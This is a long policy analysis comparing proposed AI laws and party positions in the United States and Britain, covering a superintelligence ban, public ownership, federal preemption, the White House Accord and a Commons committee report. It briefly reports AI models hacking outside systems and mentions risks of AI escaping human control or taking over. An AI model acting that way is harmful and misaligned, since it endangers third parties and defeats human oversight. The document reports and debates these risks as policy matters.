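The ban's definition of superintelligence is very broad. Sanders and Casar's summary in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* includes any system that can match or exceed human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. A second test covers systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Shengjia Zhao, who signed *Pacing the Frontier*, wrote in July that the leading developers were already "very close" to AI that exceeds even the best people on almost every measure of intelligence. Read literally, the first test could therefore cover models that companies already sell, and the new department would have to supervise their destruction.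 The second test is probably closer to what the sponsors fear.

### Allies who stop short of ownership or a pause

On 10 July, Senator Ed Markey's office published a six-part AI Accountability Agenda subtitled "Taking Power Back from Big Tech" (Office of Sen. Edward Markey, 2026). El-Sayed could have used the same subtitle, but Markey's agenda would leave the companies' owners in place.

| Part | What Markey's bills would do |
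|---|---|
| Workers | Restrict automated hiring and firing; curb surveillance at work; ban dangerous speed quotas in warehouses |
| Children and teenagers | Require privacy safeguards in chatbots; ban targeted advertising; let parents delete a child's data |
| Civil rights | Stop companies using biased algorithms for critical decisions; put a civil rights office in each federal agency that deals with AI |
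| Healthcare | Let staff override an AI system's decision, and protect those who do |
| Data centres | Require environmental reports and a federal certificate before construction; make developers pay for grid upgrades and clean energy |
| Sharing the wealth | Tax investment income like wages for people who make more than $1 million |

None of the six parts covers testing frontier models. Markey says the conversation about AI has focused too long on "what's next", and he wants to protect people from harm that is happening now. Someone who fears superintelligence would find little here to reduce that danger, though a union or a parents' group would find a good deal that addresses its concerns.

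The People's AI Action Plan is broader still and much vaguer. More than 90 organisations launched it in July 2025, just before the White House published its own AI plan. They include the Service Employees International Union, the Writers Guild of America East, many civil rights and environmental groups, and the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry. They agree that AI should serve the public before it serves "Big Tech and Big Oil", and that communities should be able to refuse some uses of AI altogether. The coalition leaves concrete policies to its members. That made it easier for so many groups to sign, but a platform committee would have to go to each of them for proposals.

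Public ownership could divide these allies. *At Netroots Nation, Progressives Divided on AI* (Jackson, 2026) describes some activists who want a "people's AI" outside Silicon Valley's control and others who reject the technology entirely. A national fund that owns half the industry would suit the first group, but the second would receive a yearly cheque from companies they want to see shrink.

### Would public directors make the companies safer?

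No one has tried this at an AI company, so the evidence comes from other industries. El-Sayed's plan cites the Norwegian state's seats on the board of the energy company Equinor, the commissions that can veto American utilities' decisions, and the Federal Reserve's public-interest directors. These precedents are imperfect because a utility commission works from outside the company, which is closer to what Bores proposes, and Norway leaves offshore platform safety to a separate regulator.

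The Tennessee Valley Authority is a better test. The federal government owns this power company, and its directors are nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate. In 2008 a dyke at its Kingston power station collapsed and spilled an enormous amount of coal ash. Public appointment wasn't enough to prevent the accident, but private utilities have spilled coal ash too, so this one case is weak evidence about which kind of board is safer.

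A reasonable argument for public ownership is that a director who owns no shares loses no money when the company delays a release. The director would also see internal test results that an outside regulator might struggle to get. Having no financial stake matters most for catastrophic risks, because shareholders would bear only a tiny part of the harm.

Much depends on who picks the directors. If Sanders's ownership bill became law before 2029, the commissioners would be nominated by Trump, who has called the warnings about AI a hoax. Congress's list and the limit of four seats per party would restrain him somewhat. Besides public safety, the commissioners would have to promote worker welfare, fair competition, environmental sustainability and the fund's solvency, and only one of the seven seats is reserved for an expert on AI safety. If voters elected the directors, candidates could campaign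 on a bigger dividend.

The dividend would rise and fall with the value of the companies, and a pause would probably cut that value, so Sanders would be giving every household a financial reason to oppose his other bill. A fixed payment from general taxation would avoid this problem, but it would also give up the idea that people should share in the industry's growth.

Forced separation could make the race worse, since the AI divisions of Google and Meta would become new companies with their own investors. El-Sayed's best answer is that public majorities on every board could agree to slow down together. Congress would need to ensure that competition law allowed this.

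The case for public directors is plausible but unproven, and it is weaker than the case for letting an outside body stop a release. El-Sayed wants both. A party that adopted only the safety agency from his plan would keep much of the protection but lose public ownership, which distinguishes him from Bores.

### Could the United States pause alone?

Stokel-Walker reports that Vice President JD Vance believes restrictions on American companies could give Beijing a strategic advantage. *Pacing the Frontier*, written by employees who are far more worried about AI than Vance is, also says that countries are under pressure not to slow down unilaterally. It asks Washington to support an international effort to develop the means of controlling the pace. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from Sanders' office, says that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei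 of Anthropic have both said they would support slowing down if others did. Sanders cites these statements as support, although they include the condition his critics insist on.

One reply is that an American slowdown would slow China as well. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) points out that Chinese companies train their models on the outputs of American ones and could steal American algorithms. Weaker American models would leave them less to copy. This seems right for a short pause, but if the pause outlasted the American lead, Chinese developers would have nobody ahead of them, even though they would also have nothing left to copy. The paper calls its proposals tentative, and it mostly aims to control when more capable models appear, which is a milder goal than stopping all advanced development.

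Sanders's main answer is a treaty. He told Cappelletti that Ronald Reagan, an "arch-conservative", had negotiated a nuclear agreement with Mikhail Gorbachev, and that "we can do that again now". His bill would commit the United States to seeking international agreements and to using export controls against anyone who tried to build superintelligence. El-Sayed wants a binding treaty with a threshold for computing power. Inspectors could plausibly check compliance, because training a frontier model takes many chips in very large buildings. But developers get more out of the same chips every year, so the threshold would have to keep falling.

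The comparison with Reagan supports negotiation better than it supports stopping first. Under the 1987 treaty both sides gave up missiles, and Reagan did not scrap America's while waiting for Gorbachev to sign. But Congress could lift a pause far more quickly than a country can rebuild an arsenal, so a short pause combined with an offer to China would be less risky than disarming alone.

Sanders also rejects the idea that there is a race worth winning. In *Pause AI Development NOW*, Sanders (2026) writes that a superintelligence that escaped human control would be "humanity's problem", not just an American or Chinese one. It would hardly matter who built a system that nobody could control, but if China could control one, an American halt might be a historic mistake. The disagreement about a unilateral pause is therefore largely about how likely people are to lose control, which Sanders does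 not claim to know. Giella (2026), in *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*, reports that Sanders allowed in a Senate speech on 1 December that the experts' fears might be misplaced, but said he would "rather be safe than sorry".

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, whose alarm about the OpenAI agents Sanders has quoted, responded to the proposed pause with "Pause to do what?" and argued that a halt could make an AI takeover more likely, according to Tech Times UK's *Bernie Sanders Wants to 'Pause AI Development NOW'* (2026). Under the bill, the new department would use the time to write rules and set up a review process. But the sponsors' summary sets no deadline, and building a cabinet department could take years. The case for waiting would weaken over that time unless safety research or the talks with China made progress.

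### Have the 2028 contenders moved?

None of the possible candidates Axios approached in August endorsed Sanders's call to stop, and most avoided the question. Ro Khanna answered that he had discussed AI with Pope Leo and that its development should follow the principles of the pope's encyclical.

Coxon's resignation a month later pushed several contenders towards regulation, but apparently not towards a halt. Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia came closest to part of Sanders's programme. Colvin reports him saying that a capable president would "rush inspectors into frontier labs" and lead the world towards a treaty. Governor Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania asked for federal rules with independent oversight. In late November Beeton still listed Khanna, Murphy, Pritzker, Newsom and Buttigieg as supporters of regulation.

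"Candidates have got to start talking about it now," Sanders said in *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban* (Wu, 2026). In September, when Republicans controlled Congress, Cappelletti considered Sanders's bill unlikely to pass. From January, Democratic committee chairs could give it a hearing and El-Sayed will be in the Senate to argue for it, but Trump could still veto it. Sanders has also sought support across party lines. In September he attended an AI conference alongside Republicans, including Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon.

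## The Republican case for one national rulebook, and the dissent within the party

Bannon is an outlier in the Republican Party, whose leaders want nearly the opposite of what Sanders wants. The Trump administration wants American companies to build AI quickly under one light national law and trusts them to police themselves on safety. Many Republicans reject some part of this approach, but they don't all reject the same part.

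### The argument for speed and a single rule

The argument starts with China. Many Republicans share Vice President Vance's worry that restrictions would give Beijing an advantage. If the country with the best AI gains a lasting military and economic lead, each month a company spends on compliance hurts the country, and the people who write safety rules rarely suffer the consequences. A country that falls behind also loses most of its influence over how others use the technology.

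Developers train a frontier model once and sell it everywhere, so a strict rule in one large state tends to become the rule for the whole country, although voters elsewhere had no say in it. The White House calls AI development "an inherently interstate phenomenon" and wants one national standard, "not fifty discordant ones". State legislators introduced more than 1,000 AI bills in 2025. Most failed, but a small start-up can't easily tell which will pass.

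Defenders of the administration add that much of the harm people do with AI is already illegal. Fraud laws still apply when a machine makes the phone call, and the agencies that oversee medicines, aircraft and banks can oversee AI in those fields too. Congress can pass narrow rules where it finds a gap, as it did in 2025 with the Take It Down Act, which deals with intimate images shared without consent. This approach is sensible for harms small enough to learn from, but much less reassuring for an engineered virus, because an epidemic could be the first clear evidence of a gap.

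### What the White House asked Congress for

In December 2025, Trump ordered his officials to write a national framework, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House releases AI policy framework focused on state regulations, power generation* (2026). They published the four-page document on 20 March 2026. The areas it tells Congress to leave alone are as important as its requests.

| Part | What Congress should do | What Congress should leave alone |
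|---|---|---|
| 1. Children | Require age assurance and protective features; give parents more control | Vague content standards and open-ended liability |
| 2. Communities | Shield households from data centres' power costs; speed up federal permits; fight AI scams; help small businesses; make sure national security agencies understand frontier models | – |
| 3. Creators | Consider letting rights holders bargain collectively with AI companies; consider protecting people's voices and likenesses from unauthorised copies | Whether training a model on copyrighted work is legal |
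| 4. Free speech | Stop the government from pressing AI providers to change content for partisan reasons; give people a way to seek redress | – |
| 5. Innovation | Set up regulatory sandboxes (schemes for trying out products under relaxed rules); open federal data for training | Creating any new federal body to write AI rules |
| 6. Workers | Add AI training to existing programmes; study how AI changes the tasks people do | New regulation of the training programmes |
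| 7. Preemption | Override state AI laws that impose "undue burdens" | Zoning, general laws on fraud and child protection, and a state's own use of AI |

The help for creators is modest. Writers and musicians could negotiate as a group without breaking competition law, but Congress would not say when an AI company needs a licence from them. The administration believes that training on copyrighted work is legal but would let the courts decide. Until the courts rule, creators would be negotiating payment for work that the companies may be entitled to use for free.

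The seventh part would stop states from regulating the development of AI, unduly burdening people who use AI for something that would be lawful without it, or penalising a developer when somebody else breaks the law with its model. If a criminal used a chatbot to break into a hospital's computers, for example, the state could prosecute the criminal but could not fine the developer for weak safeguards. The exceptions are hard to apply. A state could enforce its general laws to protect children, but a law written specifically for chatbots is not a general law, and judges would probably have to decide whether the state could enforce it.

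### What would replace the state laws?

*The White House is trying to make AI a partisan issue again*, an article in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, lists what the framework lacks. The framework would not impose reporting duties on developers of frontier models, as California and New York already do. It also doesn't cover exports of advanced chips, Section 230 (the law that protects technology companies from liability for what their users post), or discrimination by algorithms, except discrimination against political views. The article also lists large-scale job losses as missing, which is nearly right, since the framework only includes a request to study changing tasks.

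The main objection to the framework is that Congress would remove the states' duties on frontier developers without putting a compulsory national duty in their place. Brad Carson, who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Transformer that the framework was "230 on testosterone". The administration can fairly answer that ordinary law would still apply to AI companies. But ordinary law mostly works after someone has been hurt, whereas the state laws on frontier models are meant to reveal a danger beforehand. The objection is right about frontier models but weaker on children, where the White House does propose national rules.

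It is odd that a programme built around the race with China omits chips. Access to advanced chips would help Chinese developers far more than another California law would. The White House has nonetheless allowed some sales of advanced chips to China, and Transformer notes that several Republicans in Congress have openly disagreed. Supporters argue that the sales keep China dependent on American technology. They may be right, but accepting their argument means accepting that the race depends on more than speed.

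### Do state laws drive developers away?

Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic all have their headquarters in California, which passed a safety law for frontier models in September 2025. A year later, the law did not seem to bother investors. Anthropic's leaked prospectus laid out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion, and OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). These figures reflect hopes for worldwide sales and cannot show what would have happened without the law, but they do not suggest that the industry is fleeing.

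Moving would not help a developer much, because a state can generally apply its laws to any company that does business there. A developer that left San Francisco for Austin would also have to give up its Californian customers to escape California's rules. The more serious worry is that companies will withhold products, although doing so in California would be expensive. Meta withheld a version of its Llama model from Europe in 2024 and blamed unclear regulation.

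State laws on frontier models also conflict less than the White House suggests. New York's governor insisted on bringing the RAISE Act closer to California's law before signing it. Laws on everyday uses of AI are a better example of the problem. Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination would have applied to many ordinary businesses, and the state's legislators postponed it.

The two arguments for preemption are therefore strongest for different companies. State laws are most burdensome when they cover thousands of small firms that merely use AI, but the interstate argument is strongest for the training of frontier models, which a few very rich companies do, and they can afford to comply. It makes sense for Congress to write a proper rule on training, because one government should decide how dangerous a model may be.

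### The Accord and its deadlines

The administration responded to frontier risks with an agreement rather than a law. On 29 September 2026, Trump and senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) explains that the administration now uses "super intelligence" to mean all AI, so the accord's title does not refer specifically to machines that surpass humans.

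The companies accepted four layers of control. Each company is to monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, in training and after release, with particular attention to hacking and to biological and chemical threats. An internal team checks that this monitoring works, and an external auditor or evaluator checks it again. A committee of independent directors receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems found.

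These promises had no dates until 3 December, when the companies met the government's AI task force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) sets out the agreed deadlines. Each company is to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December 2026. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. The companies will also "aim" to have the board committee meet by then, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Nobody has set a date for the auditors to finish.

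Trump called the Accord "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. His adviser David Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, while Dario Amodei of Anthropic told reporters it was only "a start". The Accord has strengths: it covers dangers that the March framework barely addressed, and it took effect without a vote in Congress. Since six rival companies signed together, none has to worry that it alone is paying for auditors.

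But each company chooses and pays its own auditor, and the findings go to its own board. No law punishes a company that misses a deadline or ignores a bad report. On the day of the signing, Basu reports, *The New York Times* revealed that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. A committee of independent directors is a reasonable remedy if the directors are willing to overrule executives. The Accord acknowledges that it may one day make sense to turn the measures into law, which many Democrats would do first.

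### Ted Cruz and regulatory waivers

Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, published his own framework in September 2025. Its five headings are innovation, free speech, the patchwork of state laws, criminal uses of AI, and human dignity. The first bill to come out of it, the SANDBOX Act, deals with federal regulations that hinder AI products.

A company would apply to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy for a waiver from a particular rule. It would have to describe the risks to health, safety and consumers, and how it would reduce them. The agency that enforces the rule would review the request. A waiver would last two years, and the company could renew it for up to ten years in all. Congress would receive regular reports so it could repeal rules that turned out to be unnecessary.

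A regulation written for devices that stay the same after approval may poorly suit software that reads medical scans and improves every week. A supervised trial could show whether a looser rule is safe. The scheme's weakness is that the science office could overrule an agency that refused a waiver. That office's job includes promoting American technology, and it knows much less about scanners than the Food and Drug Administration does.

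The waivers would not affect state laws, and they have little bearing on frontier models because few federal rules apply to them. The White House included sandboxes in its framework, and Transformer's sources expected Cruz to lead the push for a bill to match it. Cruz planned to release a proposal by the end of April 2026. He later cancelled a committee session on AI legislation before the August recess, saying he wanted to focus on children's safety, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

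### Marsha Blackburn's fuller rulebook

Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee published her draft bill, the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, two days before the White House published its framework. She presented the bill as a way to write the president's wishes into law. She agrees with him that the country needs one federal rulebook, but her version contains far more than his.

Senator Marsha Blackburn's discussion draft would give developers a duty of care to their users, meaning they must take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm. According to her office's summary, *Blackburn Releases Discussion Draft of National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the federal attorney general, state attorneys general and private citizens could sue over a defective AI system. A business that substantially modified the system or deliberately misused it could also be liable. Section 230 would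 expire under the draft.

Blackburn's draft would set up an evaluation programme for frontier models in the Department of Energy, which runs the national laboratories that look after nuclear weapons. The programme would test the models and collect data on how likely they are to escape human control or be used as weapons by an adversary. The White House opposes any new body to write AI rules, but a testing programme inside an existing department might not count as one, so this is perhaps the easiest part of the draft for the administration to accept.

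Other parts contradict the White House. The law firm Alston & Bird says the main differences are over copyright, developers' liability and Section 230. Blackburn would declare that training on copyrighted work without permission is not fair use, while Trump's officials want Congress to stay out of the question. She would also require companies to report quarterly to the Labor Department on layoffs and other effects of AI on jobs, a measure that several Democrats favour.

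One provision of Blackburn's draft is hard to reconcile with its conservatism. It would require outside audits to detect political bias in AI systems, because she thinks these systems treat conservatives unfairly. The White House framework warns against government pressure on companies to alter content for partisan reasons. A Democratic administration could use a bias-audit law in ways Blackburn would hate.

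Blackburn's version of the bargain is nonetheless more coherent than the White House's. States would give up some of their power, and in return the public would get a duty of care, a right to sue and a federal testing programme. But it would take years of litigation to define a standard as general as "reasonable care", which would be hardest on small developers. Transformer suspects that the White House timed its framework to counter her bill and keep Republicans on one message. Blackburn responded politely that she looked forward to working on the president's agenda.

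### DeSantis, Rogers and Moran

Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida objects to preemption itself. When Republicans in Congress revived the idea in November 2025, he called it a subsidy to big technology companies. He argued it would stop states from protecting children, creators and political speech, and from limiting the water and power that data centres use. The next month he proposed an AI "bill of rights" for Florida. He is defending an old conservative principle that states should govern themselves unless Washington has a good reason to step in. Republicans who made the same argument about schools or health insurance cannot easily dismiss it.

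DeSantis's position is hard to reconcile with Blackburn's. She would accept a national law if it were strong enough, but he fears that Congress will pass a weak one, or that a later Congress will weaken a strong one, leaving states with no power to respond.

Mike Rogers went furthest by calling for AI development to slow down. He once chaired the House Intelligence Committee and has spent much of his career warning about China, so it is hard to accuse him of not taking the race seriously. But his call is also the weakest evidence of a movement, because he made it while running against El-Sayed, who was saying much the same.

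Representative Nathaniel Moran of Texas accepts that America is in an AI race with China and argues that safety will help America win. He could be right, because hospitals, banks and allied governments will hesitate to buy a model that might break into their systems, and a serious accident could lead the public to demand restrictions far tighter than any testing rule. Security is the clearest case, because if a developer cannot protect its models from theft, its research may end up helping China. But some tests delay a release, and a company can accept that delay more easily when it is sure of a six-month lead than when it thinks its rival is two weeks behind.

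A fourth group wants a vote on AI legislation. Josh Hawley of Missouri and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal pressed congressional leaders in September to take up their own AI bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

### From ten years to three: the attempts at preemption

Congress can override state laws in two ways. It can set a minimum standard that states may exceed, as it does with the minimum wage, or it can bar states from making their own rules on a subject. The argument over AI is about the second. A president cannot do this alone, because an executive order is not a law passed by Congress.

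In May 2025 House Republicans put a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws into Trump's main tax and spending bill, without setting a national standard for AI. Cruz rewrote the ban as a condition on federal broadband money to satisfy the Senate's budget rules. He and Blackburn then agreed to shorten it to five years, with exceptions for children and artists. Blackburn withdrew from the deal almost at once and proposed removing the ban completely, which the Senate did on 1 July by 99 votes to 1. Cruz and other supporters of the ban voted to remove it once they had clearly lost, so the opposition was smaller than the margin suggests.

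*GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) reports that Republican leaders were circulating new language by November. They hoped to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes, but failed again. Trump then signed the December order that led to the framework. In it, he also told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened some states with the loss of broadband money. These measures can pressure a state, but its laws stay in force unless a judge strikes them down.

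In June 2026, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan proposed a three-year override of state laws that was the first serious attempt to offer something in return. Large developers would have had to address and disclose catastrophic risks, while states would have given up laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that the 269-page bill also provided for twice-yearly audits of the leading developers. The draft did not win over the unions or the House commission, and one safety group thought it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

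The September offer was better still. Cruz, the Republican leader John Thune and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill that would require developers to design their most advanced models with the aim of preventing catastrophes. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could appeal to a federal court. The bill would also override state AI laws. Stan's account, based on a Reuters report, describes a dispute over who would run the safety tests. Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the talks had stalled by 29 September. Trump signed the Accord that day.

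Within about fifteen months, Republican negotiators had gone from offering nothing in return for a ten-year ban to discussing a federal power to stop a release. Trump had not agreed to any of this, and no attempt at preemption had become law by the time the Democrats won Congress.

The Democrats now have to decide what they would accept. Senators were already debating how to write AI rules quickly in the new Congress, according to the Associated Press' *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* (2026). Chris Van Hollen, who is challenging Chuck Schumer to lead the Senate's Democrats, wants mandatory independent evaluation of the leading companies and legal liability for the risks they create (Giella, 2026, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan in Chuck Schumer Senate Majority Leader*). Any such bill will need some Republican support to become law while Trump is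 president. Preemption is the concession Republicans have sought most persistently, and a Democratic platform that rules it out would give up the best bargaining chip the party has before 2029. A platform that accepts preemption would have to name the federal protections the party wants in place first.

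## What parties and governments in Britain and other countries have proposed

A British prime minister with a Commons majority faces few of the obstacles that have stalled AI law in Washington, because there are no state AI laws to bargain over and no president to veto a bill. Labour has had such a majority since July 2024, and its manifesto promised binding rules for frontier developers, but Rough found in October 2026 that it had not introduced them. Ministers had also not used their new powers under the Crime and Policing Act 2026, which let them make regulations on AI safety, mainly about illegal AI-generated content.

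Britain's next general election need not take place until 2029, so no party has had to write a new manifesto. The parties' positions on AI have to be pieced together from speeches, committee work and their 2024 manifestos. Labour's position is by far the most detailed because it is in government.

### Labour under Andy Burnham

Andy Burnham, who became prime minister in 2026, told the Liaison Committee of senior MPs on 30 November that AI able to build its own successors without human control would be a "dangerous tipping point". Britain takes over the presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027, and he wants its members to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety.

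*We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four "guardrails" for the compact. People should be able to tell when an AI system is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about the risks they know of and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. AI should serve purposes such as science and medicine and stay out of the hands of "bad actors". Burnham suggested that the experts might work inside the companies, according to a transcript published by the Labour MP Liam Byrne (*Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, 2026).

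The AI Security Institute, the government body that tests frontier models, had written to Burnham the day before. *Burnham* (Self, 2026) reports its warning that nobody has reliable evidence that today's safety methods would work on much more powerful models. The institute's leaders said they were "highly uncertain" about whether AI would outrun human oversight, but that clear evidence of a sharp acceleration might only arrive once it had begun. Cyberattacks gave Burnham a more immediate reason to act. He told the MPs that organisations had reported more AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined, and that AI tools had probably helped someone attack the Department for Work and Pensions.

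At home, he announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. The Budget had put another £500 million into testing frontier models, cyber defence and protection for schools, hospitals and councils. A cyber security bill will require essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours and extend to data centres. It would protect the targets of attacks but do little to control the developers whose models make attacks easier.

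Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, has given the government's best argument for not rushing into a law on frontier models. In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) recalled that early laws to protect children in the mills achieved little because the state could not enforce them, and that four factory inspectors were then appointed in 1833. On this view, a modern government needs people who understand the technology before it needs more laws, and Britain has over a hundred technical experts at the AI Security Institute. He also pointed out that developers now distribute increasingly capable models openly, so Britain cannot isolate itself from a dangerous one.

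His history also supports his critics. An Act of Parliament gave the inspectors the right to enter a mill without the owner's permission, but the institute has no similar right to examine a developer's models.

Narayan's other argument is weaker. At Labour's autumn conference he said Britain had effectively banned superintelligence already, because it lacked the power supply and data centres to build one and because copyright law made it illegal to train a frontier language model there. He therefore saw no need for "a bill for the sake of doing a bill". John Buyers, a lawyer quoted in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026), replied that Narayan was overstating the law. A developer that trains on unlicensed material risks a civil claim from the owners, which is less than a ban. Getty Images dropped the training part of its case against the image company Stability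 AI because there was no evidence that the training had happened in Britain. Copyright law may well encourage developers to train their models abroad, but it would not protect British people from those models.

The government has left itself room to change its position. In September Narayan (2026) wrote to Byrne that ministers were keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". A week later he complained of too much "doomerism" at Westminster and sought a middle way between that and "boomerism", according to Politics Home's *There Is Too Much Westminster 'Doomerism' About Artificial Intelligence, Says AI Minister* (2026).

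Some Labour politicians want much more. Alex Sobel introduced a bill, drafted by the campaign group ControlAI, to prevent the development of superintelligence. Bills from individual MPs very rarely become law (Out-Law News, *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*). More than 70 MPs and peers asked Burnham to support Sobel's bill, and the government answered that a ban was not the right approach (Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*).

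On jobs, Narayan has promised that the government will "never leave working people to bear the cost of this change". In a debate reproduced in Beyond the Vote's *Societal Impact of AI*, the backbencher Neil Duncan-Jordan asked for measures that might keep that promise: a levy on companies that replace large numbers of workers with AI, retraining, job subsidies and stronger social security. These are his own proposals, but they resemble what Bores and Warner want in the United States.

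Some in Labour think the party has paid too little attention to AI. Liz Kendall, a former technology secretary, wrote on the day of Burnham's appearance that Britain would only succeed if AI was a top priority for government, and that "This has not been the case so far" (Kendall (2026), in *Prepare or decline*). In July, Coleman (2026), in *Andy Burnham needs a 'sovereign and safe AI' policy*, had urged Labour to adopt a platform that combined safety with national independence in technology. Coleman doubted that Burnham's constituents were worried about access to Fable 5, an Anthropic model, but thought others would shape Britain's future if it had no say.

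### The Conservatives: cheap power and light rules

Kemi Badenoch, the Conservative leader, compares AI today to the internet in the early and mid-1990s. She wants Britain to be ahead of other countries and thinks it could easily drive AI companies away. In a July 2026 speech reported by Koopman (2026) in *Kemi Badenoch*, she warned against regulating so heavily that "the companies don't even come here in the first place". She said British industry pays four times as much for energy as American industry, so nobody will build data centres in Britain. She also wants stronger capital markets in London, so that successful companies don't have to leave to raise money.

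There is a good case for this. British AI companies raised a record $12.6 billion in the first half of 2026, almost three quarters of the venture capital invested in the country. Most of them build products on other companies' models, and they could move abroad. If they did, Britain would lose the jobs and tax revenue and would still be affected by whatever American and Chinese developers released. A government with no successful AI companies of its own would probably find it harder to be heard in international talks.

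The argument about energy prices is much stronger than the one about regulation. A law confined to frontier models would affect almost none of those start-ups, and investors did not seem to mind the government's manifesto promise to pass one, although they may have stopped believing it. Badenoch said of AI, "The cat's out of the bag. We can't control it." She was talking about competition between countries, but her claim is nearly the opposite of what Burnham told MPs in November.

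Conservative views on AI vary. Rishi Sunak set up what is now the AI Security Institute when he was prime minister, and Burnham credited him for it in front of the Liaison Committee. A Conservative leader who wanted a stronger safety policy could present it as a continuation of Sunak's.

### The Liberal Democrats, the Greens and Reform UK

The Liberal Democrats' 2024 manifesto promised a single regulatory framework for AI across the whole economy, and common international standards for testing, monitoring and audit. A company that uses AI to choose tenants and set insurance prices has to deal with several regulators, and one set of principles could give it more certainty and be easier to follow. But rules general enough to cover both a letting agent and a frontier developer may be too vague for the developer. The party is also willing to regulate a product before most people own one. In November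 2026 it called for restrictions on the sale of smart glasses "before it's too late".

In its 2024 manifesto, the Green Party of England and Wales called for a precautionary approach to AI. It wanted to match British rules to Europe's and to protect artists' copyright and the rights of workers whose conditions change because of AI. It is reasonable to expect developers to show that a system is safe, because the people who would suffer from an accident have not agreed to the risk. Matching European rules would also cost less than writing new ones, since any company that sells AI in the European Union already has to follow them, but Britain would be adopting rules on which it had no vote.

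Reform UK contributes mainly through its policies on speech and energy. In July 2025 it promised to repeal the Online Safety Act, which requires online services to deal with illegal content and protect children, because it regards the law as a threat to free speech. A regulator with power over harmful content could stray into policing opinions, and the danger grows if most people get their information from a few chatbots. But the Act covers some chatbots as well as social media, so repeal would also remove protections for children who use them. In its 2024 programme, Reform promised to scrap Britain's net zero climate target, which it blames for high power bills. Badenoch's complaint about data centres is similar. Neither of Reform's promises deals with frontier models.

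These passages are much shorter and vaguer than the Bores plan. British parties have not yet had to compete over AI in a general election, and in the 2024 campaign few voters would have noticed if a party had said nothing about it.

### The ten gaps in *Guardrails for growth*

The best evidence of what British parties might agree on comes from the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, which Byrne chairs. On 13 October 2026 it heard from people who had left OpenAI and Anthropic over safety, then put their evidence to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, according to its *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). The committee published its first report five weeks later.

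The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) begins with the economy, citing OECD estimates that AI could add between 0.4 and 1.3 percentage points a year to British labour productivity growth. The committee calculates that this would make the economy up to £400 billion larger after ten years. It argues that this will happen only if businesses and the public trust AI, and that recent incidents have damaged their trust. Many people would find this plausible, but the committee's figures measure the value of using AI, not how much a safety law would increase its use.

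The committee found ten gaps in British law. Burnham's guardrails, which he announced twelve days later, would help with most of those gaps if countries made the guardrails law.

| Gap in British law | Nearest part of Burnham's guardrails |
|---|---|
| 1. No definition of acceptable harm or risk | – |
| 2. No legal power for the government to get access to models | An offer of independent evaluation by the AI Security Institute |
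| 3. No independent verification of safety claims | Independent experts check developers |
| 4. Weak controls on training, containment and use inside the company | People can tell when AI is going wrong and step in |
| 5. No evidence of safety required before release | Developers are open about what they know |
| 6. No compulsory reports of incidents | Developers report incidents quickly |
| 7. No power to restrict or halt a release | "Step in", though he did not say who would |
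| 8. Too few safeguards for a release that nobody can reverse | Keep AI out of the hands of bad actors |
| 9. Poor arrangements for liability and redress | – |
| 10. Too little protection for whistleblowers | – |

The eighth gap matters most for open-weight models. Anyone can download and run them, and the developer cannot take the copies back after publishing a model. The first gap is less obvious but affects nearly all the others. An independent expert can measure how much a model helps someone plan a cyberattack, but the committee thinks the government, accountable to Parliament, should decide how much help is too much.

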